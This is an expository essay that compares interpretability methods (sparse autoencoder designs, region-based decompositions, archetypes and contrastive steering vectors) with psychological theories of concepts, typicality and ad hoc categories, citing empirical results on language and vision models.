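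## Sparse autoencoders and the kinds of concept each design can recover

The design of a sparse autoencoder limits which sets of activations a single latent can pick out. Researchers have to choose that design, even though they don't have to choose a concept in advance, as they would when training a probe for ambition.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder scores each latent by taking a weighted sum of the entries of the activation x and adding an offset, as a linear probe does. A rule then turns the scores into levels of activity, most of which are zero. The most basic design uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive scores unchanged.

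The decoder then rebuilds x as closely as it can. Each latent has a direction. The decoder multiplies the directions (d₁, d₂ and so on) by the latents' levels (z₁, z₂ and so on) and adds up the results, along with a fixed vector b:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to reduce the average of this loss over many millions of activations:

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

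The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalises activity, and a larger λ favours fewer and weaker active latents. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise, training could double the length of each direction and halve the levels, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Two popular variants change the rule for which latents are active. JumpReLU sets a latent's score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and its sparsity penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their levels. TopK keeps only the k highest scores for each activation, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

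A latent's region of activity is the set of activations for which the latent is above zero. For a latent to stand for "bird", this region should include the activations for birds and exclude nearly all others.

### Half-spaces, angles and distances

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out, for each design, the shape of the region in which a latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum passes a cut-off, so its region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). Such a latent can match a concept only if the concept is linearly separable from everything else in the data, and human categories don't seem to have this limit.

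In TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores too. If we ignore the offsets, multiplying an activation by ten multiplies every score by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. The regions where latents are active are therefore wedges that widen outwards from the origin. TopK can separate concepts that lie at different angles, but not concepts that differ only in their distance from the origin. It also assigns the same number of latents, k, to every activation, which makes sense only if every concept varies in the same number of independent ways.

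Models' concepts probably don't all meet these conditions. Days of the week need two dimensions because they form a circle, while truth may need only one. Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that replaces the weighted sum with a distance. Each latent has a point in activation space, which they call a prototype, and its score is −λ times the squared distance from x to that point, where λ is a scaling factor. SpaDE then sets the latents' levels to the non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and are closest to these scores. One level or many can be non-zero, so different concepts can use different numbers of latents. A penalty pulls active prototypes towards the data.

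In the earlier two-number example, suppose SpaDE has one prototype at the average bird, (2, 0), and another at the average non-bird, (0, 0), and λ is 0.25. An item at (1.5, 0) gets 0.75 for "bird" and 0.25 for "non-bird". An item at (6, 0) gets 1 for "bird", although it is four units past the prototype. With only two prototypes, the regions are still half-spaces. If training adds a third prototype at (6, 0), the item there gets 1 for the new latent and 0 for "bird".

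So a SpaDE region is bounded only on the sides where there are other prototypes. Because the levels must add up to 1, SpaDE assigns every activation to some prototype, even an activation that resembles nothing in the training data. A person using a prototype with a cut-off could say that such an item belongs to no known category.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the four designs on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's items and on nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but never more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per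 cent of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

The results on real networks were similar but less stark. In small language models trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, SpaDE's best latents had the highest F1 scores for all ten classes of photograph and perfect scores for four, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

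These tests suit SpaDE in some ways. The artificial concepts were compact clusters, which are easy to separate by distance, and every item belonged to exactly one concept. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE would do worse if distance didn't separate the concepts, and that it can split a concept into special cases. The F1 score also treats membership as all or nothing, so a perfect score for "tench" doesn't show that the latent activates more strongly for more typical tench.

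### Attributes, atoms and definitions

The decoder's sum can support two theories of concepts, depending on what counts as the concept. A penguin's activation might be the sum of latents for "bird", "swims" and "black and white". Taken together, these latents look like the attribute lists that Rosch and Mervis collected. The "bird" latent alone looks more like one of Fodor's atoms, because it has a direction and an activation level but no parts, and the dictionary contains no account of what makes something a bird.

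Both readings treat the latents as independent, which is only partly true. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured how much pairs of latents interact by combining the overlap of their directions with how often and how strongly they are active together. Latents that were active together overlapped less in more constrained designs than in designs with freer encoders. The design therefore partly determines how independent the attributes look.

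The classical theory requires a definition, which is stricter than a sum. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, provide one using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs sets of objects with the attributes they share. They treat a concept as a set of items and each latent as an attribute. To test whether latents define "bird", one first lists every latent that is active on all the birds. The list would include a latent for "has feathers" but not one for "flies", because penguins don't fly. One then finds every item on which all the listed latents are active. If these items are the birds and nothing else, the latents define "bird".

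Combining latents in this way also overcomes part of the half-space limit. When the days of the week form a circle, no single straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, but three ReLU latents together can. One latent's boundary cuts off Tuesday, another's cuts off Thursday, and the third's cuts off the weekend, so only Monday, Wednesday and Friday activate all three. Zhang and colleagues proved that a finite set of ReLU latents can isolate a concept if and only if no non-member lies inside, or arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex shape containing its members. (A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) If temperatures lay along a straight line, no such set could isolate "extreme temperature", because mild temperatures lie between the very cold and the very hot.

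On artificial data, a single ReLU latent had an F1 score of only 0.405 for a cluster surrounded by others, while seven latents together reached 0.887. For photographs of tench, using five latents raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain was much smaller for one-star restaurant and shop reviews on Yelp, where three latents raised the score from 0.541 to 0.590. A single TopK latent gave the best score from either design for 12 of the 15 concepts in the study. Its region already has several boundaries because other latents can outrank it.

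Zhang and colleagues then tested the human concept of starting with a given letter, which has an undisputed definition and so fits the classical theory perfectly. They examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they took the latent with the smallest region that covered at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with it. This region roughly matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The region for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", so the latent seems to stand for something like "b near the start".

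### Centres and spreads

Prototype theory has a closer counterpart in a method that is not a sparse autoencoder at all. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of regions using a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. The model describes an activation in region k as a centre plus local variation:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

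Here μₖ is the average position of the region, and Wₖ contains ten directions in which its members tend to differ. For example, one region in Llama-3.1-8B is centred on genres of fiction, with one direction towards fantasy and another towards television series. The centre is like a prototype, and the directions describe how members differ from it. A difference-of-means vector leaves out this variation.

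The model also learns how to measure distance within each region, so a given step away from the centre counts for less along a direction in which members commonly vary. Unlike a linear probe's score, the likelihood of an activation under the "bird" region falls as the activation moves away from the centre in any direction, so an item at (6, 0) would have a lower likelihood under that region than one at (2, 0). Assigning an activation to a region still involves a contrast, because it compares the likelihoods under all the regions.

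Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Some regions were as narrow as a single word, "National", in different contexts, while wider concepts spread over several neighbouring regions. "Emotions", for instance, covered regions for happiness and surprise. A language model classified 61 per cent of the regions it examined as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. A concept as general as emotion may therefore have several centres.

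They also tested whether the parts of each decomposition correspond to variables that the model uses. In one benchmark, researchers swap part of an activation and check whether the model's answer about an entity, such as which continent it is on, changes accordingly. On the continent task in Gemma-2-2B, the regions scored 85.7 per cent and an existing sparse autoencoder scored 71.7. Using only the regions' centres gave the same result, so the model's information about continents lies mainly in which region an activation is in. For the variable tracking the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres cut accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent, so some of what the model represents is variation around a centre, which a list of prototypes would miss.

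Shafran and colleagues found that 96 per cent of a typical decomposition into a centre and local variation was interpretable, against 29 per cent for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less even than the previous one because they used a different test for each method. Annotators checked whether the local variation placed an activation among similar neighbours, whereas a sparse autoencoder latent counted as interpretable only if its published description related to the text.

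### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors combined regions and prototypes in a different way. In his theory of conceptual spaces, objects are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. A concept is a convex region of this space, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. A prototype is a focal point of the region, often an extreme one rather than an average.

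*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this theory to vision models. It proposes that each activation is a sum of a few mixtures, each a weighted average of landmark points called archetypes. A patch of a photograph might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The weights in each mixture are never negative and add up to 1, so the possible mixtures of one group of archetypes fill a convex shape with the archetypes at its corners. The set of all points made by adding one point from each shape is called a Minkowski sum, which gives the Minkowski representation hypothesis its name.

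The way attention works gives a mathematical reason to expect this structure. In vision and language models, each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from different tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and the model adds the outputs of its heads. The output of attention is therefore always a sum of convex mixtures. However, the vectors that a head averages come from the image being processed, so the mathematics guarantees corners for each image, but not fixed corners such as "rabbit" that recur across images.

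Fel and colleagues call their evidence from DINOv2 preliminary. They found that about ten archetypes per image reconstructed its patches as well as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents did, though those archetypes came from the image's own patches. The archetypes also tended to be active in groups. Moving in a straight line from one activation to another quickly led away from any real activations, while stepping between neighbouring activations did not. Fel and colleagues count this in favour of the hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points should stay inside it. The result fits the hypothesis only if the activations at the two ends draw on different groups of archetypes, or if real activations fill just a small part of the shape.

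Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer aren't enough to recover the groups, since many different collections of shapes have the same Minkowski sum. Researchers would need more information, such as the attention weights.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces the general concepts of a smaller one with more specific ones, rather than keeping both. In a small autoencoder, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as ordinary characters. In larger ones, they found separate latents for the digits and the letters in base64. Researchers call this splitting. In a related effect, absorption, the general latent remains but is inactive on some cases that have their own latent. For example, a latent for birds might be active on every bird except penguins, which have a separate latent.

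*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) traces both effects to the penalty on activity. Suppose a model represents a plain bird as a vector b and a penguin as b + p, where b and p have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with the directions b and p reconstructs the penguin perfectly with both latents at a level of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A second dictionary has b and the direction halfway between b and p. The halfway latent reconstructs the penguin perfectly by itself, at a level of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. For a plain bird, the penalty is λ with either dictionary. Training should therefore favour the second dictionary, in which the "bird" latent is inactive on penguins, even though the model represents a penguin as a bird with something added.

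If every bird in the data belonged to a subtype with its own latent, the general "bird" latent would have nothing left to reconstruct, and the concept would split into its subtypes. Dorrell proves more generally that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. In a strict hierarchy, "penguin" would be active only when "bird" is, so an optimal sparse dictionary can't contain such a hierarchy, and we can't tell from its absence whether the model has one. As the dictionary grows, its categories become finer until each direction in the data has its own latent. The dictionary is then closer to a record of individual cases than to a set of general concepts.

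The proof concerns perfect solutions to the loss, and a real encoder only approximates them. Dorrell found that trained autoencoders met the conditions on their training data but increasingly broke them on less similar data. Zhang and colleagues found that real absorption is messier than the penguin example. In one autoencoder, the latent for "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that start with "s". On 306 of them, a latent for the fragment "st" was active instead, but that latent also covered "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". On average, about half of the tokens that such a latent covered didn't start with the letter it had absorbed. The penalty explains why inputs are split among latents, but the splits need not follow a human hierarchy.

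### Hierarchies and curves

Several newer designs try to preserve hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six designs on activations from three image models. They linked a specific latent to a general one if the general latent was usually active whenever the specific one was. A picture of a tennis racket, for example, should activate "tennis" as well as "tennis racket".

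Most designs produced hierarchies of only two levels, but a Matryoshka design produced deeper ones. In this design, a smaller number of active latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own, so general latents remain useful. It put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also put angels under birds and grouped swimming pools with billiards, the latter probably because the image model had learned from captions that used "pool" for both. Another design built a fixed hierarchy into the autoencoder. The right latents were active together, but the "specific" ones were often no more specific than the "general" ones.

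Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form of absorption. Even when both latents were active, a stronger activation of "tennis racket" did not reliably come with a stronger activation of "tennis", and the specific latent was often the stronger of the two. This makes it harder to read graded membership from a latent's activation. A very clear case of tennis might activate "tennis" only weakly because "tennis racket" has absorbed some of the activation.

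In the classical theory, the definition of one concept often includes another, as the definition of "bird" includes "animal". If a latent for "animal" is inactive on a robin, the cause may be absorption, which is a property of the autoencoder rather than the model.

Concepts that vary continuously cause a similar problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the day of the week, which form smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds) in Llama-3.1-8B. An autoencoder could represent a manifold with a few latents that are active across all of it and whose levels act as coordinates. It could also tile the manifold with latents that are each active on one small part.

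Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on 500 million tokens and counted how many latents each shape needed. None of the designs gave the compact solution, and reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents that solution would use. The autoencoders mixed the two strategies, with many overlapping latents that were each active on part of a shape. For the shape representing calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that were active on years with the same last digit.

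The autoencoder still preserves the shape, since it can't reconstruct activations well otherwise. But researchers usually name latents one at a time, and giving each stretch of the timeline its own name hides that the model represents years as a continuum. To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups of latents that were active together more or less often than chance would predict. They found shapes for temperature, colour and political leaning, and one they had not looked for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They regard the method as a workaround, because latents that belong to several shapes make the groups harder to separate.

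### The yellow shovel

If latents work like a list of attributes, adding an attribute should leave the others in place. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the phrase "yellow shovel" to keep the latents of "shovel" and add those of "yellow". They first confirmed that sufficiently large autoencoders can behave this way, using artificial activations made by adding known directions together.

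For the main experiment, they wrote 200 sequences that each started with a noun and added up to five adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active at the noun. They calculated the share of the bare noun's latents that were no longer active after adjectives were added. This share was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It rose as they added adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The main results come from a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, and the pattern was similar in models with up to 27 billion.

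Bolik and colleagues tested several explanations for the loss and found no single cause. When they applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers, they found that about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle of the network had been active there, usually at the noun itself. Most of these latents now had scores near zero and few had strongly negative ones, so the adjective had not pushed them far below the cut-off. Absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces the one for "shovel", could have explained the loss, but Matryoshka autoencoders, which should suffer less from absorption, lost latents at similar rates. Overlap between the directions of different latents also seemed unlikely to explain the whole loss. The lost latents were slightly harder to describe in words than those that remained.

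The measure counts a barely active latent as much as a strongly active one. It also counts every latent active at the noun, which could include latents for grammatical information such as "this word follows an article". If a latent like that turned off when an adjective came between "a" and "shovel", the loss would have nothing to do with shovels.

The expectation is also questionable on psychological grounds, because an adjective can change which other attributes people associate with a noun. In Medin and Shoben's study, "large" changed the material people associated with spoons. A large spoon is still a spoon, as a definition would predict, but its attributes aren't simply those of a spoon plus "large". The autoencoder experiment is good evidence against treating latents as a simple list of attributes, but weaker evidence that autoencoders depart from human concepts, because human concepts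 don't always combine like lists either.

### The model's concepts and ours

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can reasonably reply to many of these findings that an autoencoder is meant to describe the model's concepts, which may differ from ours. Zhang and colleagues argue that the region where a latent is active is itself a concept, and that the latent seems to mix unrelated things only when described in human vocabulary. On this view, "b near the start" may be the concept that Gemma uses. Bolik and colleagues found some support for this reply in a separate experiment on typicality. The overlap between two words' sets of latents was almost unrelated to human ratings, but it did track how similar the model's activations were.

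That support is limited, because an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations would probably preserve much of the similarity between them whether or not its latents matched the model's concepts. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence of a match. Both dictionaries in the penguin example reconstruct every bird perfectly, and only the penalty determines which one training favors. Bhalla and colleagues similarly point out that different sets of latents can cover a curve equally well, and suggest that this may be why training the same autoencoder twice can produce different dictionaries.

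When Hindupur and colleagues gave the same DINOv2 activations to all four designs, the resulting latents matched the classes to different degrees. Since the model was the same each time, at least some of the differences came from the autoencoders. To show that a latent reflects the model rather than the autoencoder, researchers need evidence beyond how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. For example, they can test whether changing the latent changes the model's answers in the way its supposed meaning predicts.

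The reply also doesn't justify the human-language names researchers give to latents. Even if "b near the start" is a real concept of the model's, a researcher who labels that latent "starts with b" will be wrong about "getBean", where the b is not the first letter.

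## Steering vectors and the assumption that a concept stays the same across contexts

Probes and sparse autoencoders read a model's activations without changing them. Steering changes the activations, which lets researchers test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. The usual method makes the same change whatever the input, so it can work reliably only if a concept stays much the same across contexts.

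### From paired answers to a vector

A standard procedure is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, illustrates it with impatience. Researchers collect a few hundred questions with two lettered answers, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. They run each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. Both times they record the activation at that letter, at one layer near the middle of the network. They subtract the patient activation from the impatient one and average the results over all the questions:

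s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

This is the same difference-of-means vector that a nearest-mean probe uses as its weights. The averaging should cancel whatever is particular to one question, such as the sums of money. To steer, researchers multiply s by a strength λ and add it to the activation at the same layer, at every step while the model writes:

a → a + λs

A positive λ should make the model more impatient, and a negative one more patient.

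### The same push at any dose

The added term λs doesn't depend on a, so steering adds the same vector for a question about money as for one about exercise. This makes sense only if impatience has the same direction in both. Braun calls this assumption universality. If it held for gender, "actor" minus "actress" would point the same way as "man" minus "woman" and as "homme" minus "femme" in French.

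Using a strength λ also assumes what Braun calls scalability, meaning that an activation further along the direction has more of the concept. This makes sense for size or for how positive a review is, but it is harder to say what twice as much "bird" or "French" would be. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found directions in small networks where distance along them distinguished different classes rather than degrees of one thing.

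Researchers grade steering vectors on the assumption that a behaviour scales with the vector's strength. They measure how much the model favours one answer letter over the other at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the averages. They rate a vector higher if its line is steeper, and set no limit beyond which the model shows too much of the behaviour.

Under prototype theory, adding too much of a steering vector can make an item less typical of the concept. In the earlier two-number example, birds average (2, 0) and non-birds average (0, 0), so the steering vector is (2, 0). Adding it once moves the average non-bird exactly onto the average bird. Adding it three times moves the average non-bird to (6, 0), which is four units from the average bird, farther than the two units it started at. Adding any amount to an already typical bird makes it less typical. A non-bird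 at (0, 5) moves to (2, 5) when the vector is added once, and is still five units from the average bird because the vector changes only the first number.

A large dose therefore produces something like a caricature. The subtraction removes what the examples and non-examples have in common and keeps what sets them apart. If the non-birds are mammals, the vector might contain feathers and beaks but not eyes or lungs. Adding a lot of it exaggerates the feathers and the beak beyond those of any real bird and leaves everything else alone, much as a cartoonist enlarges a politician's nose. The result is easy to tell from a mammal but isn't a typical bird. (People do sometimes regard an extreme member as the best example, particularly when a category serves a goal.)

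In practice, stronger steering often degrades the text. Panickssery and colleagues found this when they had GPT-4 and human readers rate open-ended answers. At strengths of 1 and −1, though, scores on a general knowledge test fell by only a couple of percentage points. One hypothesis in Braun's thesis is that strong steering moves the activation outside the region the model normally uses, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. If so, the point at (6, 0) may not represent an extreme bird, or anything else meaningful, in the model.

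### Questions that move the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested how well one vector fits many items. They used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as impatience or willingness to manipulate people. For each behaviour, they made seven vectors from differently worded training prompts, using 250 pairs of prompts per vector, and tested each vector on 500 new questions from the same set.

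Averaged over the 36 behaviours, all seven kinds of prompt shifted the answers in the intended direction. But on about a third of the questions, steering made the model favour the intended answer less. The thesis, a longer version of the study, reports that this share ranged from 29 to 43 per cent depending on the kind of prompt, and from 3 to 50 per cent across individual behaviours. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, answers to around half of the questions shifted the wrong way, roughly what one would expect from a push in a random direction.

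These figures include every move in the wrong direction, however slight. Some of the failures may also come from the answer format, since Daniel Tan and colleagues found that models tend to favour particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes", even when the training data are balanced. But the test questions came from the same sets as the training questions, so this was an easy test of universality. Tan and colleagues found that steering had less effect when they added new instructions to the prompt.

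Braun and colleagues found that the geometry of the training data predicts which behaviours are easy to steer. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and also when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector.

The thesis also reports that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. The vector is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If the differences are all about equally long, a ratio of two means that their average cosine with the vector is 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. So even for the easiest behaviours, the vector averages quite different directions. The lengths varied little within each behaviour, which suggests that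 choosing the wrong steering strength was not the main problem.

However, agreement among the training pairs doesn't guarantee successful steering. When Braun added explicit instructions to the training prompts, the differences within the pairs agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. All the pairs for a behaviour contained the same two instructions, one encouraging it and one discouraging it, so the closer agreement may only reflect the repeated wording.

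Vectors for the same behaviour also differed between kinds of prompt, with cosines from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. This is partly because researchers recorded some activations at the answer letter and others just before it. Still, if two nearly perpendicular vectors can both make a model more impatient, there is little reason to call either one the direction of impatience.

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour as a coherent direction. The evidence is a correlation in one model, and the thesis acknowledges that this doesn't establish the cause. The results still count against universality for many of the behaviours, because a single vector failed on a large share of very similar questions.

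### Categories made for a purpose

Some psychologists would expect a fixed vector to work poorly in some contexts, because they think human concepts change with context too. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people make up to achieve a goal. One was "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These share few attributes, and the dog is much more like other mammals than like the stereo.

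In one experiment, Barsalou gave people a short scenario, the name of a category such as "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia", and six items. They picked out the items that belonged, then ranked all six by how good an example each was. Across the whole study, typicality varied as much in these categories as in ordinary ones such as fruit. But these categories were much less established in people's memories than the ordinary ones, so people were probably putting them together on the spot.

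According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people build such categories from a goal rather than from examples. Someone in Glasgow who wants a holiday destination they can reach by train with few stops might think of Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris without ever having seen examples of the category. Contrastive steering can't start this way because it needs examples. A researcher could collect stories about house fires and subtract the activations for things left behind from those for things saved. The resulting vector might capture how precious something is, the attribute the category's members share. It would help little with "things to pack in a suitcase", where being small and light matters more.

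Barsalou also thought that context affects ordinary concepts. He proposed that only part of what people know about a thing is active at any one time. The word "basketball" may always remind people that the ball is round, but they may not think about its ability to float unless water is nearby.

Much of the later evidence appears in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, by a critic, Scott (2003). When Barsalou asked American students to judge birds from an American point of view, they rated robins and sparrows as highly typical, but they chose swans and peacocks when he asked them to take a Chinese point of view. In a study by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people who read about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their morning break then rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than they otherwise would. Barsalou also found that two people's ratings correlated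 at only 0.30 to 0.60 on average. When the same people rated the same items again up to a month later, the two sets correlated at about 0.80.

Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, go further and propose that people may construct every concept afresh each time they use it, so that its stability is an illusion. The Open Encyclopedia recommends keeping this idea separate from Barsalou's ad hoc categories, which people invent for a particular situation, such as a fire. Casasanto and Lupyan's proposal also covers familiar concepts such as bird, which would never be the same twice.

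Scott doubts that the concepts change, because the students may have been rating a different concept, "bird from a Chinese point of view", while their concept of a bird stayed the same. He adds that people mostly changed their own ratings for moderately typical items, where a rating scale leaves the most room to vary.

Scott's view is the more convenient for steering. If a model worked in a similarly simple way, each activation would be the sum of a part for the word and a part for the context. A change of context would then move every word's activation by the same vector, and the difference between "bird" and "fish" would be the same in every context. But if the context moves "bird" and "fish" differently, the difference between them also changes, and a vector computed in one context will be at least slightly wrong in another.

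### How context moves words inside a model

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these movements in 23 language models without chat training, from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept" followed by the word, and into five other sentences, which asked about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. They then subtracted the neutral activation from each of the others to measure how each context moved the word's activation.

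The words moved by different amounts and in different directions, and the leading direction explained only 7.3 to 14.6 per cent of the variance in these movements. The variation did follow some patterns. In four models with detailed figures, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words tended to deviate less from the average direction than abstract words did (−0.21 to −0.41).

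Hu and colleagues therefore describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that discards a "structured residual", the part of the movement that is specific to each word and related to its meaning. These correlations are modest, so concreteness and density account for only a little of this residual. If the pattern extends to steering, it would be a particular problem for abstract concepts, which researchers often want to steer.

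The figure of 7 to 15 per cent probably understates how well a single vector works. It comes from principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average movement first, so it would describe how the words differ from that average rather than how much of their movement the average captures. Another of the study's measures implies that a word's movement was typically about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. The average movement is therefore a rough guide to where a context will move a word, but it misses a lot.

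Hu and colleagues also found that context moves concepts in similar ways across models. The similarities between movements in one model predicted how new words would move in three others much better than shuffled similarities did. They suggest that concepts are stable in their relations to one another but flexible in how each responds to context, which would make both Barsalou and Scott partly right. However, their contexts were a handful of short templates, very different from the goals and situations that Barsalou studied. They also measured only the movements that context caused, and did not test whether a vector adjusted for those movements would steer better.

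### Whether working on average is enough

An engineer could reply that steering doesn't have to respect the structure of a concept as long as it works on average. Steering needs relatively little data, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds almost no computation. According to Braun's thesis, partly satisfying the assumptions is often enough. Someone who wants a chatbot to be slightly more cheerful on average over thousands of conversations may not mind if a third of the replies become slightly less cheerful.

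In that case the reply seems right, but it makes steering much less interesting as evidence about concepts. If a vector works on average, the direction has some influence on the behaviour, but the model's concept may be something more complicated that the vector only partly overlaps with. The average is also a poor measure when individual failures matter. A vector meant to prevent manipulation would be hard to defend if it made manipulative answers more likely on a third of questions, even if it made them less likely on average.

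### Curved and conditional steering

Newer methods let the push vary with the activation. An early one, from Shashwat Singh and colleagues in 2024, shifts and stretches activations so that their average and spread match those of the examples. This should reduce caricatures, because the target is the whole range of examples rather than a point beyond their average.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) replaces the straight line with a learned curve, in models that generate images from text. Software first estimates the position z of an activation along the curve γ. It then moves a distance α along the curve and adds the difference between the two points:

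a → a + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

If the curve is a straight line, the difference is the same everywhere and this is ordinary steering. On a circle, the difference changes with position. A quarter turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) adds (−1, 1), while the next quarter turn, to (−1, 0), adds (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first vector. A method like this could suit the days of the week, which no single vector can step through in order. It doesn't assume a constant direction, but it still uses a single scale for how much of the concept is present. It also adds the same vector to any two activations at the same position on the curve, however much their contexts differ in other ways.

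*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the preferred steering direction varies across regions of activation space, even within a single training set. Its method adapts both the direction and the size of the push to the region. The push was generally larger where the paired examples were further apart. On a set of questions about being more corrigible (willing to accept correction), however, this relation was slightly reversed and the method did worse than a fixed vector. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a method that learns a different intervention for each context, on the grounds that a single vector can't be right for all of them if the representation varies with the input.

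If gains from these methods hold up on new data, they are evidence that the best push is not always the same. New data is needed because a curve can always fit the training data at least as well as a straight line, and a flexible method can overfit. But even a real gain doesn't show that the concept itself is curved or changes with context. The layers after the intervention are non-linear, so the same concept may need different pushes to have the same effect on the output. A training set may also mix several behaviours, each with its own fixed direction. And if different regions of activation space do need different vectors, the model could represent one concept with several prototypes or with remembered examples.

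Barsalou also described a more specific kind of variation, in which the item stays the same and the purpose changes. For example, a dog is among the first things to save from a fire but a very poor choice to pack in a suitcase. To support his account, researchers would have to show that the best steering vector for "dog" differs between a story about a fire and a story about packing, and that the difference corresponds to how people judge the dog in each.

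## Graded membership and typicality

Categories such as birds and furniture have better and worse examples, and the same item can be a good example of one category and a poor example of another. Items can also vary in how clearly they belong to a category. Penguins are poor examples of birds, but nobody doubts that they are birds, whereas people disagree about whether bookends are furniture. A tool that looks for graded concepts in a model might detect differences in typicality, in membership, in both or in neither.

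### Poor examples and doubtful members

Rosch collected the best-known typicality ratings, for 48 items in 1973 and 552 items in 1975. She asked people how well each item fitted their idea or image of what the category's name means. Rosch and Mervis report that people give these ratings reliably and that the ratings predict performance on several other tasks.

Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg studied membership itself in *Natural categories* (1978). They asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked them again in a later session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers in the later session. According to Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes*, up to 25 per cent of answers about doubtful items changed.

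The changes of mind matter because disagreement alone could mean that each student had a different firm definition. Someone with a firm definition should give the same answer twice. Lack of knowledge explains some of the changes, since few people know whether euglena (a single-celled organism) is an animal, but students also hesitated over whether a woman is an animal. The philosopher Timothy Williamson would object that a word like "furniture" may have an exact boundary that speakers know only in part. On that view, the students were unsure where the boundary lay, and being furniture is not a matter of degree.

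Psychologists usually measure typicality by an average rating and degree of membership by the share of people who say the item belongs to the category. Penguins score low on typicality as birds but close to 1 on membership. Bookends, as furniture, score in the middle on both.

### Odd numbers and the threshold model

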